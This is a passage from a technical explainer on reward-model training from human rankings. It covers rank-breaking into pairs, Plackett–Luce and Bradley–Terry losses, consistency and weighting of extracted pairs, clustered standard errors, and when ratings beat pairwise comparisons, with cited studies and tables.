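| 6 | 15 | 3 | 7.10 | 6.43 | 1.53 |
| 9 | 36 | 4 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 190 | 10 | 32.80 | 27.14 | 2.65 |

Splitting a ranking of four answers into pairs and weighting them equally keeps 94% of the evidence that a full Plackett–Luce fit would use. The share is 88% for nine answers and falls towards 75% for very long lists. Splitting short rankings therefore loses little evidence, and the main danger is the false precision. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that for a linear reward model the full-ranking estimate has a smaller variance than the pairwise one.

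The loss from splitting a ranking into pairs also depends on the noise. If perceptions have normal noise, as in Thurstone's Case V, a full ranking is worth 2.25 pairs for three answers, 3.61 for four and 10.9 for nine. These values come from the expected positions of K sorted draws from a normal distribution. Splitting the ranking and fitting Case V to the pairs loses almost nothing, because the win counts behave in the same way. The split ranking is still worth 2.25, 3.60 and 10.8 pairs, and even for very long lists it keeps 95% of the information.

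The two models differ because Plackett–Luce treats a low place as stronger evidence than a high one. It assumes Gumbel noise, whose long upper tail sometimes lifts a mediocre answer to the top but whose short lower tail rarely drops a good answer to the bottom. For four evenly matched answers, the places from first to last change an answer's fitted score in proportion to 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. The step from third to last counts three times as much as the step from first to second, whereas a plain count of wins makes every step equal. Under symmetric normal noise, counting wins is close to ideal. A developer who doesn't know which kind of noise better describes the judges can't be sure that a full fit to rankings of nine really provides the extra 14%.

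### False precision in test accuracy

Most developers never publish a standard error for an individual score, but they publish a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs (pairs not used in training). If those pairs come from rankings, the same problem arises with a slightly different factor.

If a reward model's order of K answers is unrelated to the judge's, its expected accuracy is 50%, and the number of pairs on which the two orders agree has a variance of K(K − 1)(2K + 5)/72, a standard result for Kendall's rank correlation. If the pairs were independent, the variance would be K(K − 1)/8, which is smaller by a factor of (2K + 5)/9. A standard error for the accuracy that treats the pairs as independent is therefore too small by a factor of 1.20 for rankings of four and 1.60 for rankings of nine.

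A test set of 1,000 rankings of nine contains 36,000 pairs. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.26 percentage points, but the correct figure is 0.42. An improvement of half a point over chance would therefore look like 1.9 standard errors when it is really 1.2. The ratio between the two standard errors changes when the reward model is better than chance, so this example indicates the size of the problem but can't be used to correct every test set.

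### When the answers differ in quality

The figures so far assume evenly matched answers. When answers are unevenly matched, the number of independent pairs a ranking is worth depends on which pairwise choices we compare it with.

One Plackett–Luce ranking of four answers with equal scores is worth 3.83 pairwise choices. If the scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the ranking is worth 4.5 choices between random pairs of those answers, but only 2.4 choices between evenly matched answers. These figures come from calculating the ranking's Fisher information and comparing the average variance of the six score gaps with what pairwise choices would give.

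Both changes happen because a comparison carries little information when one item is much better than the other. Random pairs lose more information than rankings do, because a ranking always includes the closer comparisons between neighbours. If the gaps became very large, the ranking of four would be worth close to six random pairs. It would still carry little information, because nearly all of it would come from the three pairs of neighbours, and even those results would be easy to predict.

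The simulation with 1,024 items shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Hajek and colleagues spread the scores evenly between −2 and 2, so that the best item would beat the worst 98% of the time. Breaking the rankings into pairs then multiplied the squared error by about six, compared with four when all items had equal scores.

The correlation of 1/3 changes as well. In the earlier example with Plackett–Luce weights of 14, 5 and 1, the correlation is 0.11 between the strongest answer's two wins and 0.42 between the weakest answer's two losses. Standard errors can therefore be too small by different factors for different answers, and the (K + 1)/3 rule becomes a rough guide for groups of similar answers. A method that measures the dependence in the data will handle both cases.

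### Redundant pairs in questionnaires

Psychologists met this problem in personality and motivation tests that ask people to rank statements about themselves. Maydeu-Olivares and Brown (2010), in *Item response modeling of paired comparison and ranking data*, fit Thurstone's model to such rankings as an item response model, which estimates a personal trait, such as motivation, from someone's answers. Their purpose differs from scoring essays or AI outputs, but they also start by converting each ranking of n items into n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

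Their model includes the dependence between pairs that a simple split ignores. Two pairs that share an item have correlated errors, with a covariance equal to the variance of that item's noise, while pairs that share no item have zero covariance. When people make pairwise choices instead of ranking, the model adds a new error to every choice, which allows cycles and weakens the correlation. If this new error made up half the variance of each perceived gap, the correlation between two choices that share an item would be 0.16 instead of 0.33 when the items are equally good. Separate choices by one person may therefore not be fully independent either.

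The dependence matters when researchers test whether the model fits. The test compares the model's predictions with the observed win rate for every pair and correlation between every two pairs. Its degrees of freedom are normally the number of these statistics minus the number of fitted parameters. With rankings, some of the statistics follow from others, so Maydeu-Olivares and Brown also subtract n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, the number of ways to choose three items from n.

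Each trio has one redundancy because a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Write X for "A beats B", Y for "B beats C" and Z for "C beats A", each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false. If all three were true or all three were false, there would be a cycle, so a ranking always makes one or two of them true. XY + YZ + XZ therefore always equals X + Y + Z − 1. If you know the three win rates and how often two of the pairs of statements are true together, you can calculate how often the third pair is.

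In one of the paper's examples, 1,080 volunteers ranked nine features of a job, such as challenging work and job security, by importance. The 36 pairs produce 666 statistics, and the model has 52 parameters, which leaves 614 degrees of freedom before the correction. The correction subtracts one for each trio of items, and nine items contain 84 trios, so the corrected number is 530. The paper prints 594, apparently because it subtracts 20, the number of trios among six items. The error has little effect on the conclusion, since the index of misfit per degree of freedom is about 0.067 by the paper's formula instead of the printed 0.062.

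Correcting the degrees of freedom removes duplicate statistics from a test of fit. The number of duplicates depends only on n, not on the noise or the gaps in quality. The effective number of pairs concerns the precision of the scores, so researchers have to calculate it separately, even though both corrections arise because a ranking cannot contain cycles.

Maydeu-Olivares and Brown also tested how ignoring the dependence between pairs affects estimates of people's traits. In simulations with pairwise choices among six or twelve items, estimates that ignored the dependence had a correlation of about 0.998 with estimates that accounted for it. Treating dependent pairs as independent can therefore leave the estimates almost unchanged, which agrees with the small loss from splitting short rankings. The simulations did not compare standard errors, so they don't show whether ignoring the dependence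 distorts them.

### Error bars that treat the ranking as the unit

The remedy is to treat each ranking as one observation, however many pairs it contains. If a developer fits Plackett–Luce to the full rankings, the usual standard errors already do this, and they are correct when the model's assumptions hold. A developer who fits a pairwise model needs to calculate the standard errors with a different formula or a resampling method.

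The formula is known as a sandwich estimator, or as clustered standard errors. Zhao and Xia prove that it gives the right large-sample variance for a broad family of estimates from split rankings:

variance of the scores = H⁻¹ V H⁻¹ / n

Here n is the number of rankings, H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood for one ranking's pairs, and V is the variance of the gradient across rankings. A ranking's gradient is the direction in which it would move the scores, and how strongly. To estimate V, the developer adds up the gradients of all the pairs within each ranking and calculates the variance of these totals. The ordinary formula assumes that V equals H, which reduces the expression to H⁻¹/n.

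With four evenly matched answers, a ranking's gradient for answer A is the number of wins A gets minus the expected 1.5. The possible totals are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their variance is the 1.25 found earlier, whereas independence would imply 0.75. The sandwich formula accounts for this difference using the data, so the developer doesn't need to know the correlation or assume that the answers are equal. The same method works for a linear reward model, with one gradient for each feature weight. It needs many rankings, because a few totals give a poor estimate of V.

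One can instead model the dependence directly. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews models that do this and considers them more realistic, but warns that they are numerically difficult to use. Exact formulas can also require a lot of computation for full rankings. Han and Xu's formula for the variance of a Plackett–Luce score sums over every possible order of the items. A race with 14 horses has 14!, or about 87 billion, possible orders, so they chose not to use the full-ranking estimate on their horse-racing data. Averaging over the observed rankings avoids that sum.

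The bootstrap needs even less theory. The developer draws whole rankings at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, refits the scores, and repeats this many times. The spread of the refitted scores estimates the standard error of the original scores. All the pairs from a ranking must stay together, because drawing them individually would destroy the correlation between them, which the standard error needs to reflect.

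Rastogi and colleagues apply the same principle to comparing two groups. Their permutation test pools the rankings, then repeatedly reassigns whole rankings to the groups at random, splits them into pairs, and recalculates the difference between the groups. Rastogi and colleagues prove that the test keeps its stated rate of false alarms even when it uses all the dependent pairs. The test detected differences in taste by gender, age and region in the rankings of ten kinds of sushi described earlier, both with all 45 pairs from each ranking and with five disjoint ones.

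To estimate the standard error of a reward model's test accuracy, the developer calculates the share of correctly ordered pairs within each ranking, then divides the standard deviation of those shares by the square root of the number of rankings. This works directly when all the rankings have the same length. If the same judge produced many of the rankings, errors may also be related across rankings, and the developer should resample or cluster by judge.

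## Training on rankings: which pairs may be extracted and how to weight them

Treating each ranking as one observation gives valid error bars, but the scores may still be wrong. An estimate is *consistent* if it converges to the true scores as the data grow without limit, and *efficient* if it gets close to them with little data. Depending on which pairs a developer extracts, splitting rankings may make the estimate only slightly less efficient, or it may make it inconsistent, so that the scores stay wrong however many rankings the developer collects.

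### Why dependent pairs can still give the right scores

Suppose A beats B two thirds of the time, and the reward model already predicts this. When A wins, the loss pushes their scores apart with a strength of 1/3, and when B wins, it pushes them together with a strength of 2/3. A wins twice as often as B, so the pushes cancel on average.

Under the Plackett–Luce model, every pair in a ranking follows Bradley–Terry when considered alone, so the average gradient from each pair is zero at the true scores. Averages add even when the terms are correlated, so the total gradient from all six pairs in a ranking of four also averages zero, and with enough data training settles on the true scores. The correlation only affects how far the total gradient strays from zero in a limited dataset, and therefore how efficiently training uses the data.

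This argument assumes that the developer keeps the pair A and B whichever of them wins. A rule such as "keep the pair ranked first and second" breaks that assumption, because the judge's choices determine which items are ranked there.

Suppose four answers, A to D, have Plackett–Luce weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that each beats the next with odds of 2 to 1. A comes first and B second with probability 8/15 × 4/7. B comes first and A second with probability 4/15 × 8/11. The odds between these two results are only 11 to 7, or about 1.6 to 1. They are lower than 2 to 1 because the developer records the pair more often when B wins. A then takes second place with probability 8/11, while B takes second place after an A win with probability 4/7.

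### The consistency condition

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, worked out exactly which choices of pairs give consistent estimates. Under Plackett–Luce, a developer who pairs an answer with one ranked below it must pair it with every answer ranked below it and weight those pairs equally.

A Plackett–Luce ranking is a series of rounds, and the answers competing in each round are known before the judge picks the winner. By Luce's axiom, the odds that answer A wins a round instead of answer B depend only on the weights of A and B. Pairing the winner with every other answer in the round preserves those odds, but pairing it with only some of them, chosen by their final places, makes the pairs depend on the results of later rounds.

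Of the 63 ways to choose which pairs of places to keep from a ranking of four, only seven pass. The table shows four of the 63, with the score gaps a Bradley–Terry fit would give with unlimited data. The true gap between neighbours is ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Passes? | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Gap C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | Yes | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Best against each of the other three | Yes | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
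| Adjacent places only | No | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Best against worst only | No | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.92 |

Training only on adjacent pairs understates the gaps between items because it counts too many upsets. Pairing only the best item with the worst exaggerates the gaps. If B comes first, A will rarely come last, so most upsets drop out of the data and A appears to beat B with odds of 5.5 to 1.

Pairing the best answer with each of the others gives the right scores, but it uses only the judge's first choice. When the answers are evenly matched, it keeps information equivalent to 1.5 independent pairs, out of 3.8 for the full ranking.

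*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, an earlier paper by Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, proved that adjacent pairs give the right scores only if all the items are equally good. In its simulations, estimates from all pairs were about as accurate as a full Plackett–Luce fit, and estimates from adjacent pairs were worse. The paper also used 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating the full fit to all of them as the truth, and the adjacent-pair estimates did not converge to it.

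Both papers estimate scores by solving a set of equations about win rates rather than by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. Zhao and Xia proved that the same condition is necessary and sufficient for the loss. They also allow extra weights that depend on which two answers are in the pair, provided the weight is the same whichever one wins. A developer may therefore count comparisons between two particular answers double, but may not count a pair double because the judge placed the two answers far apart, since that weight depends on the result.

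Choosing pairs at random is also safe. A developer who can use only one pair per ranking can pick two answers at random before seeing their ranks. Under Plackett–Luce, pairing the top-ranked answer with a random other answer also works, because each of the others is equally likely to be chosen.

### What changes under other kinds of noise

The condition depends on the Gumbel noise in Plackett–Luce. If the noise is normal, as in Thurstone's model, only using all pairs with equal weights avoids bias, so pairing just the best answer with each of the rest gives biased scores. If the noise is the mirror image of Gumbel, which corresponds to a judge who ranks from the bottom up by repeatedly removing the worst answer, each answer has to be paired with all the answers above it. Pairing the worst answer with each of the rest meets this requirement, but pairing the best with each of the rest does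 not.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues also ask whether any single pair of places is enough. Under Plackett–Luce, third against fourth is enough in a ranking of four, because only two answers remain in the last round. Under mirrored noise it is first against second, and under normal noise there is none. (An example in the 2014 paper assigns the first two cases the other way round, which contradicts its own theorems.)

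Extracting all pairs from a ranking and weighting them equally passes in all three cases. That makes it a good default, since few developers know which kind of noise describes their judges.

When a ranking contains ties, some of the pairs it implies may be unusable. Khetan and Oh study judges who give only a partial order, such as a best answer, two answers tied in the middle, and a worst one. This order implies five pairs, but under Plackett–Luce only the three that include the best answer are usable. An answer can be used as the winner of a pair only if the judge has placed every other answer above or below it. The judge didn't rank the two middle answers against each other, so their pairs with the worst answer can't be used.

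A judge who sorts the four answers into two good and two bad leaves no usable pairs. If the developer keeps the four pairs that match a good answer with a bad one anyway, the odds that A beats B in the example are 2.6 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The same problem can arise when a developer turns coarse ratings into pairs and drops the ties.

### Datasets that keep only the best and worst answers

A standard reward model, as Lambert describes it, trains on pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. A developer with rankings of four answers might keep only the top-ranked answer as chosen and the bottom-ranked one as rejected. The resulting data look cleaner because, in the example, the truly better answer is the chosen one in 89% of these pairs, against 75% of all pairs. A reward model tested on the same kind of pairs will also look more accurate, but only because the test is easier.

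This makes the fitted scores overconfident. They predict that A beats D 98% of the time, when the figure should be 89%. The fit also stretches the gaps unevenly, multiplying the one at the top by 2.4 and the one at the bottom by 1.3. The training loss would not reveal this, because the fitted scores reproduce the odds in the selected pairs almost exactly.

How much harm this does depends on the reward model and its use. A flexible model can learn the stretched scores, and in the example they still put the answers in the right order. If the developer uses the scores only for best-of-N sampling, only the order matters, so the bias may be harmless. In reinforcement learning the size of the gaps also matters, because the training objective combines the scores with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Adjusting that penalty can offset a uniform stretch, but not one that is larger at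 the top of the list than at the bottom.

A less flexible model may not avoid this problem so easily. If its score is a weighted sum of fixed features, it generally can't stretch the gaps between good answers more than those between bad ones, so the fit is a compromise. The model may then give some features too much weight relative to others, which can change how it ranks new answers. Mixing best-against-worst pairs with ordinary pairs adds another difficulty, because the two sources imply different score gaps for the same two answers.

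### How to weight the pairs

The consistency condition requires equal weights within a round but allows different weights for different rounds. Khetan and Oh derive an error bound for every such choice and recommend

weight of each pair = 1 / (K − rank of the higher answer)

In a ranking of four, the best answer's three pairs each get a weight of 1/3, the second answer's two remaining pairs each get 1/2, and the last pair gets 1. Each round, made up of one answer's pairs with the answers ranked below it, then has a total weight of 1. This makes sense because all the pairs in a round share the winner's noise.

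Khetan and Oh tested these weights on simulated partial rankings, in which each judge saw 128 of 1,024 items and ranked the top few. The weighted pairs were as accurate as the full Plackett–Luce fit and more accurate than equally weighted pairs. In Zhao and Xia's simulation, which used only ten items, a procedure close to the full fit was somewhat more accurate than Khetan and Oh's weights when there were many rankings.

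For evenly matched answers, the same method we used for equal weights shows that Khetan and Oh's weights keep about 97% of the evidence in a ranking of either four or nine answers. Equal weights keep 94% for four answers and 88% for nine.

When m answers remain and all scores are equal, the Plackett–Luce loss pushes the winner away from each of the others with a strength of 1/m, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss does so with a strength of 1/2. Weighting each Bradley–Terry pair by 1/m therefore gives the same gradient as the Plackett–Luce loss, apart from a constant factor. For a ranking of four, the weights are 1/4 for pairs won by the first-ranked answer, 1/3 for those won by the second and 1/2 for the pair won by the third.

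Neither set of weights is consistent under normal noise, which requires equal weights. For rankings of four, a developer using either set would risk inconsistency to gain at most six percentage points in efficiency. For rankings of nine, the possible gain is twelve points, but only if the judges' noise resembles Gumbel noise.

### Fitting the whole ranking

A developer can avoid choosing pairs by minimising the Plackett–Luce loss itself. Zhu and colleagues compare the two approaches for reward models whose score is a weighted sum of features. If s₁ is the score of the answer that the judge ranked first, s₂ the score of the next, and so on, the losses for one ranking are

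full loss = −Σₖ ln( e^(sₖ) / (e^(sₖ) + e^(sₖ₊₁) + … + e^(s_K)) )

pair loss = −Σ ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))) ), summed over all pairs with i ranked above j

When four answers have equal scores, the full loss is ln 24, or 3.18, and the pair loss is 6 ln 2 = ln 64, or 4.16. The full loss spreads probability over the 24 possible orders, while the pair loss spreads it over all 64 combinations of pair outcomes, including cycles that no ranking can produce.

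Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge on the true weights if the rankings follow Plackett–Luce. Their bound on the error of the pair estimate is proportional to

√( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where d is the number of features, n is the number of rankings, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The n counts rankings and not the pairs extracted from them, so the guarantee gives no credit for turning one ranking of nine into 36 pairs.

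The bound for the full loss has an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root, which makes it 16 times looser for rankings of four and 81 times looser for rankings of nine, ignoring other constants. Zhu and colleagues think this factor probably comes from a loose proof rather than from a real disadvantage of the full loss. Their result for large samples favors the full loss. As n grows, the variance of the full-loss estimate approaches the inverse of the Fisher information, while the variance of the pair estimate approaches a larger value given by the sandwich formula.

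Their simulation supports the large-sample result. They drew three-dimensional features and true weights from a normal distribution, generated between 10 and 500 rankings, and fitted both losses. For both K = 4 and K = 9, the error of each loss shrank as the number of rankings grew, and the full loss had the smaller error. The difference was larger for K = 9, which is consistent with the efficiency figures.

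The simulated judges followed Plackett–Luce exactly, which favours the full loss. When real judges don't follow the model, the two losses can converge to different scores even with unlimited data, and an estimate close to the full fit isn't necessarily accurate. On the sushi rankings, Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that estimates from all pairs approached the full fit more slowly than in simulations, which they attributed to Plackett–Luce describing the data poorly.

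Speed was the original reason for splitting rankings, but it matters little for reward models. Nearly all the computation goes into running a language model on each answer, and calculating the loss from the K scores takes trivial arithmetic whether or not the ranking is split.

### Long lists and repeated answers

The number of ranked answers may vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose half the prompts have rankings of four answers and half have rankings of nine. A ranking of four yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the longer rankings make up 86% of a loss summed over pairs. The reward model will then fit those prompts closely at the expense of the others. For example, if annotators ranked more answers for coding prompts than for medical ones, the sum would favour coding only because its rankings were longer.

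The usual remedy is to average the loss over the pairs within each prompt, so that every prompt counts equally. In the example, this reduces the share of the longer rankings from 86% to 50%.

If the only aim is statistical precision, averaging gives long rankings too little weight, because a ranking of nine answers carries more evidence than a ranking of four. For a ranking of K evenly matched answers, the variance of the summed gradient is (K + 1)/3 times what it would be if the pairs were independent, so the most precise way to combine rankings is to divide each one's summed loss by K + 1. The longer rankings then have 75% of the influence. The full Plackett–Luce loss, summed over rankings, gives them about the same influence without adjustment.

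But a reward model also has to work on new prompts. Nine answers to one prompt give a lot of information about that prompt but perhaps little about others, which is a reason to move back towards equal weights. A developer can treat 50% and 75% as the ends of a reasonable range and choose a value within it by testing on new prompts.

Extracting every pair from a ranking also repeats each answer. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. If a developer shuffles all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass uses each answer in up to eight separate updates. Each update involving the top answer raises its score, based on the same text and the same judgement. A large model can learn to recognise that text instead of learning what made the answer good.

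When the InstructGPT team shuffled the pairs, their reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They then kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element and averaged the loss over those pairs. The reward model stopped overfitting and did much better on held-out data.

When the pairs from a ranking are kept together, training sums the pushes on each answer's score before updating the model. The answer ranked fifth of nine has four wins and four losses, so its pushes cancel exactly if all scores are equal. In shuffled data, separate updates would push the same answer's score up and down at different times. Grouping also saves computation, because the model scores each of the nine answers once, while scoring both answers in each of 36 separate pairs would take 72 runs.

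Averaging only keeps long lists from dominating the loss, so grouping is still needed to prevent the repeated updates that occur when the pairs are in different batches. The full Plackett–Luce loss groups the answers automatically because it is computed from all K scores at once.

The developer should also keep a prompt's pairs together when dividing data into training and test sets. If the training set shows that the judge preferred A to B and B to C, it already implies that the judge preferred A to C. A test that included A against C would measure the model's memory as well as its judgement.

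### Listwise and pairwise training in recent experiments

The calculations predict only a small advantage for the full loss on short lists. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the losses by training simulated robot arms to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. The model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five images of the robot's attempts at a time by how close each was to completing the task. One group of reward models learned from these rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss, and another with the Bradley–Terry loss on all the implied pairs. A third group learned from separate choices between two images.

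Katkuri and colleagues trained every method for 182 rounds with four queries per round, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts at the end of training, with Plackett–Luce first and all-pairs second.

| Task | Rankings of 3 | Rankings of 4 | Rankings of 5 | Separate pairs | Oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 74 / 83 | 86 / 84 | 81 / 89 | 89 | 86 |
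| Close door | 40 / 44 | 48 / 52 | 54 / 47 | 39 | 100 |
| Press button | 22 / 36 | 41 / 45 | 26 / 7 | 38 | 88 |

Plackett–Luce did better than all pairs in three of the nine comparisons and worse in six, with an average success rate of 52% against 54%. The largest difference was on the button-pressing task with rankings of five, where Plackett–Luce succeeded 26% of the time and all pairs 7%. The p-value for that difference was 0.045 before correcting for the number of comparisons and 0.405 after. Katkuri and colleagues take the result as a hint that the full Plackett–Luce loss may help with longer rankings. The evidence is weak, because the study used five seeds and found no clear difference in the other eight comparisons.

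In any case, the experiment could not have detected the predicted advantage. For evenly matched items, using all pairs from rankings of this length keeps 92% to 96% of the evidence, while the standard errors in the success rates were 3 to 22 percentage points.

In theory, four rankings of five images carry as much information as about 22 independent pairs, more than five times as much as four separate choices. More surprisingly, then, the models trained on separate choices did no worse than those trained on rankings, succeeding 55% of the time on average. They matched the oracle reward on the drawer task, which left no room for improvement. On the door and button tasks they fell far short of it, so the number of judgements was probably not the main obstacle. The judge may have made more mistakes when it had to rank several similar images, or made systematic mistakes that more judgements would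 not correct.

Katkuri and colleagues also tried a single ranking of three in each round of the drawer task. The success rate fell from 74% to 49% with Plackett–Luce and from 83% to 55% with all pairs. Individual seeds ranged from 0% to 100%, so this too is only rough evidence that the amount of feedback matters.

Other theoretical work also leaves the choice open. According to Katkuri and colleagues, Lee, Yi and Oh prove that longer rankings can reduce the number of queries needed, which earlier bounds, such as those of Zhu and colleagues, did not show. But the same study found that splitting the rankings into pairs worked better in practice than the full Plackett–Luce loss.

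*RewardAnything* (2025) reports a result with language models that seems to favour lists more clearly, but the result gives no reason to prefer either the Plackett–Luce or the Bradley–Terry loss compared above. Its reward model reasons in writing about several answers together before scoring them. When the developers converted the training lists into pairs, the model's accuracy on their benchmark fell to about 73%, ranging from 70% on coding to 79% on safety. The conversion changed what the model reads as well as how it learns. A model that sees four answers side by side can notice an error in one by comparing it with the other three, which it can't do when it sees only two. The Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry losses both train a model that scores each answer separately, so it makes no such comparisons with either loss.

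## What ratings carry, and when they beat comparisons

Ratings record how far apart a judge thinks the answers are, while rankings and pairwise choices record only their order. But people may be less consistent when they give numbers than when they compare, so ratings carry more information only if the extra detail outweighs any added noise.

### What a choice loses by recording only the sign

Suppose a judge's rating of an answer equals its true quality plus normal noise with variance σ². The difference between the ratings of answers A and B then equals the true gap plus noise with variance V = 2σ². This difference has Fisher information 1/V about the true gap, however large the gap is.

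Now suppose we keep only the sign of the difference, which tells us which answer got the higher rating. For a gap of d, A wins with probability p = Φ(d/√V). When the answers are equally good, p changes with d at a rate of 1/√(2πV) and p(1−p) is 1/4. The Fisher information is the squared rate divided by p(1−p), so

information in the sign = (1/(2πV)) ÷ (1/4) = 2/(πV)

The sign therefore keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the two ratings.

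A judge who compares A and B directly may be less noisy than this. If the noise in a direct comparison has variance W, a choice between close answers carries information 2/(πW). This exceeds the 1/V from two ratings only if V is more than π/2 times W, meaning that the standard deviation of rating differences is more than about 1.25 times that of direct comparisons.

One reason W might be smaller is that Thurstone's correlation r is positive, which reduces W to 2σ²(1−r). This reduction doesn't apply to ratings made separately. If σ is the same in both formats, a choice carries more information than two separate ratings when r is above 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. r may well be that high for near-duplicates, but it may not be for two answers that take different approaches.

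The choice loses more information as the gap in quality between the answers grows. When the gap equals one standard deviation of the noise, the better answer wins 84% of the time and the choice keeps 44% of the information. At two standard deviations, it keeps 13%.

Ranking more answers at once reduces the loss. The table compares ranking K evenly matched answers with rating them exactly, using the normal-noise values from the earlier calculation of what a ranking is worth.

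| Answers ranked together | Share of the ratings' information that the order keeps | Ratio of rating noise to ranking noise (variances) above which the ranking wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 72% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 77% | 1.31 |
| 9 | 87% | 1.15 |

Two separate choices among four answers would keep only 42% of the information. If judges already read four or nine answers to a prompt, exact numbers would add fairly little to a ranking, unless ranking that many answers makes the judges noisier.

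### Coarse scales, severity and drift

Real ratings carry less information than this ideal because a five-point scale forces the judge to round. The loss depends on how wide each category is compared with the noise. If a category is as wide as the noise's standard deviation, rounding loses about 8% of the information. At two standard deviations, rounding loses about 25%, and the break-even ratio for a pair falls from 1.57 to 1.18. At four, a rating retains 64% of the information for an answer on the boundary between two categories, but only 26% for one in the middle of a category, because nearly every judge gives that answer the same number.

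Judges also differ in severity, which cancels from the difference between two ratings if the same judge gives both. If different judges rate the two answers, and severity varies between judges with variance τ², V grows to 2(σ² + τ²). If ratings were otherwise exactly as noisy as direct comparisons, they would lose their advantage for close answers once τ² exceeded 0.57σ².

To correct for harsh or lenient judges, developers can subtract each judge's average rating, but this works only if each judge has rated many answers assigned at random. Otherwise a harsh judge looks the same as a judge who happened to get bad answers. A single average also can't correct for drift, where a judge becomes stricter or more lenient during a session. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) says that judges may also favour the middle of the scale, which makes large differences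 in quality look small. Pairwise choices avoid drift and differences in strictness between judges because the same judge compares both answers at the same time.

### Noise per judgement in seven tasks

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured how noisy ratings and comparisons are on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers and randomly assigned each worker to one format. Some workers gave a number for every item, and others saw pairs of items and picked the one with the larger number. Shah and colleagues then turned the numbers into choices by comparing each worker's answers on consecutive questions.

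This tests whether choices can be better than ratings. They can't be if people compare two items by rating each one and subtracting, because both methods would then produce the same errors. Anyone could turn the ratings into an order, and processing data can't add information. If people compare items differently, their choices could carry information that their ratings don't.

The table gives the revised figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks the error is the share of judgements on which workers disagreed with each other.

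| Task | Error, direct choices | Error, choices derived from ratings | Median time, choices | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
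| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct choices had the lower error in six tasks. The exception was taglines, which is probably the task most like judging AI answers.

A choice can have a lower error rate than two ratings and still carry less information. If we treat all the pairs in a task as having the same gap, the error rates for piano notes imply that V is about 2.3 times W, which is enough for one choice to carry more information than two ratings. The error rates for ages imply a ratio of only about 1.4, so two age ratings would carry more information than one choice, even though they put the two people in the wrong order more often.

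The case for choices is stronger once we count time. Workers who made choices took 44% to 73% as long as those who gave ratings. If both formats are equally noisy, a choice between close items gives more information per minute when it takes less than 64% as long as two ratings. Choices were that fast in every task except taglines, assuming each item appeared in one pair. The saving would probably be smaller for long AI answers, where judges spend most of their time reading.

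Shah and colleagues also compared the formats by minimax risk, the worst-case error of the best possible estimation method. With enough judgements spread evenly over the items, this risk changes with the number of items and judgements in the same way for both formats. The better format therefore depends only on the two noise levels and the range of true qualities, so a developer who finds that ratings work better for 100 answers need not switch to comparisons for 10,000.

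The theorem doesn't give the boundary between the formats. In the 2014 version, if true qualities range from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the upper and lower bounds for pairwise choices differ by a factor of more than 500 million. The ratio of 1.57 is much more specific, but it applies only to items close in quality with normally distributed noise.

In three tasks, Shah and colleagues also estimated the items' true values from the judgements of five workers at a time. The average squared error was 0.36 for choices and 0.35 for ratings when counting spelling mistakes, and 0.44 for choices and 0.51 for ratings with piano notes. For distances, it was 0.17 for choices and 0.33 for ratings, but this large apparent advantage for choices is doubtful. The estimates are the same in both versions of the paper, although the error rate for distance ratings is 46% in the first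 version and 20% in the second. The estimates from ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the true distances, which fits an error rate of 46% much better than one of 20%.

Shah and colleagues advise developers to measure the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one. When there are no known answers, developers can use averages of many ratings instead. For example, if an answer with an average rating one point higher wins 76% of direct comparisons, the comparison noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so W is 2. In that case, for close answers, two ratings carry more information than one choice if the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation below 1.25 points.

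### When ratings and choices disagree

Ratings and pairwise choices may also measure different things. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had crowdworkers and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge answers written by Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. The judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 and separately chose between pairs of answers, with "equal" as an option. Bansal and colleagues counted the two formats as consistent if both gave the same winner or both gave a tie.

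| Result | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

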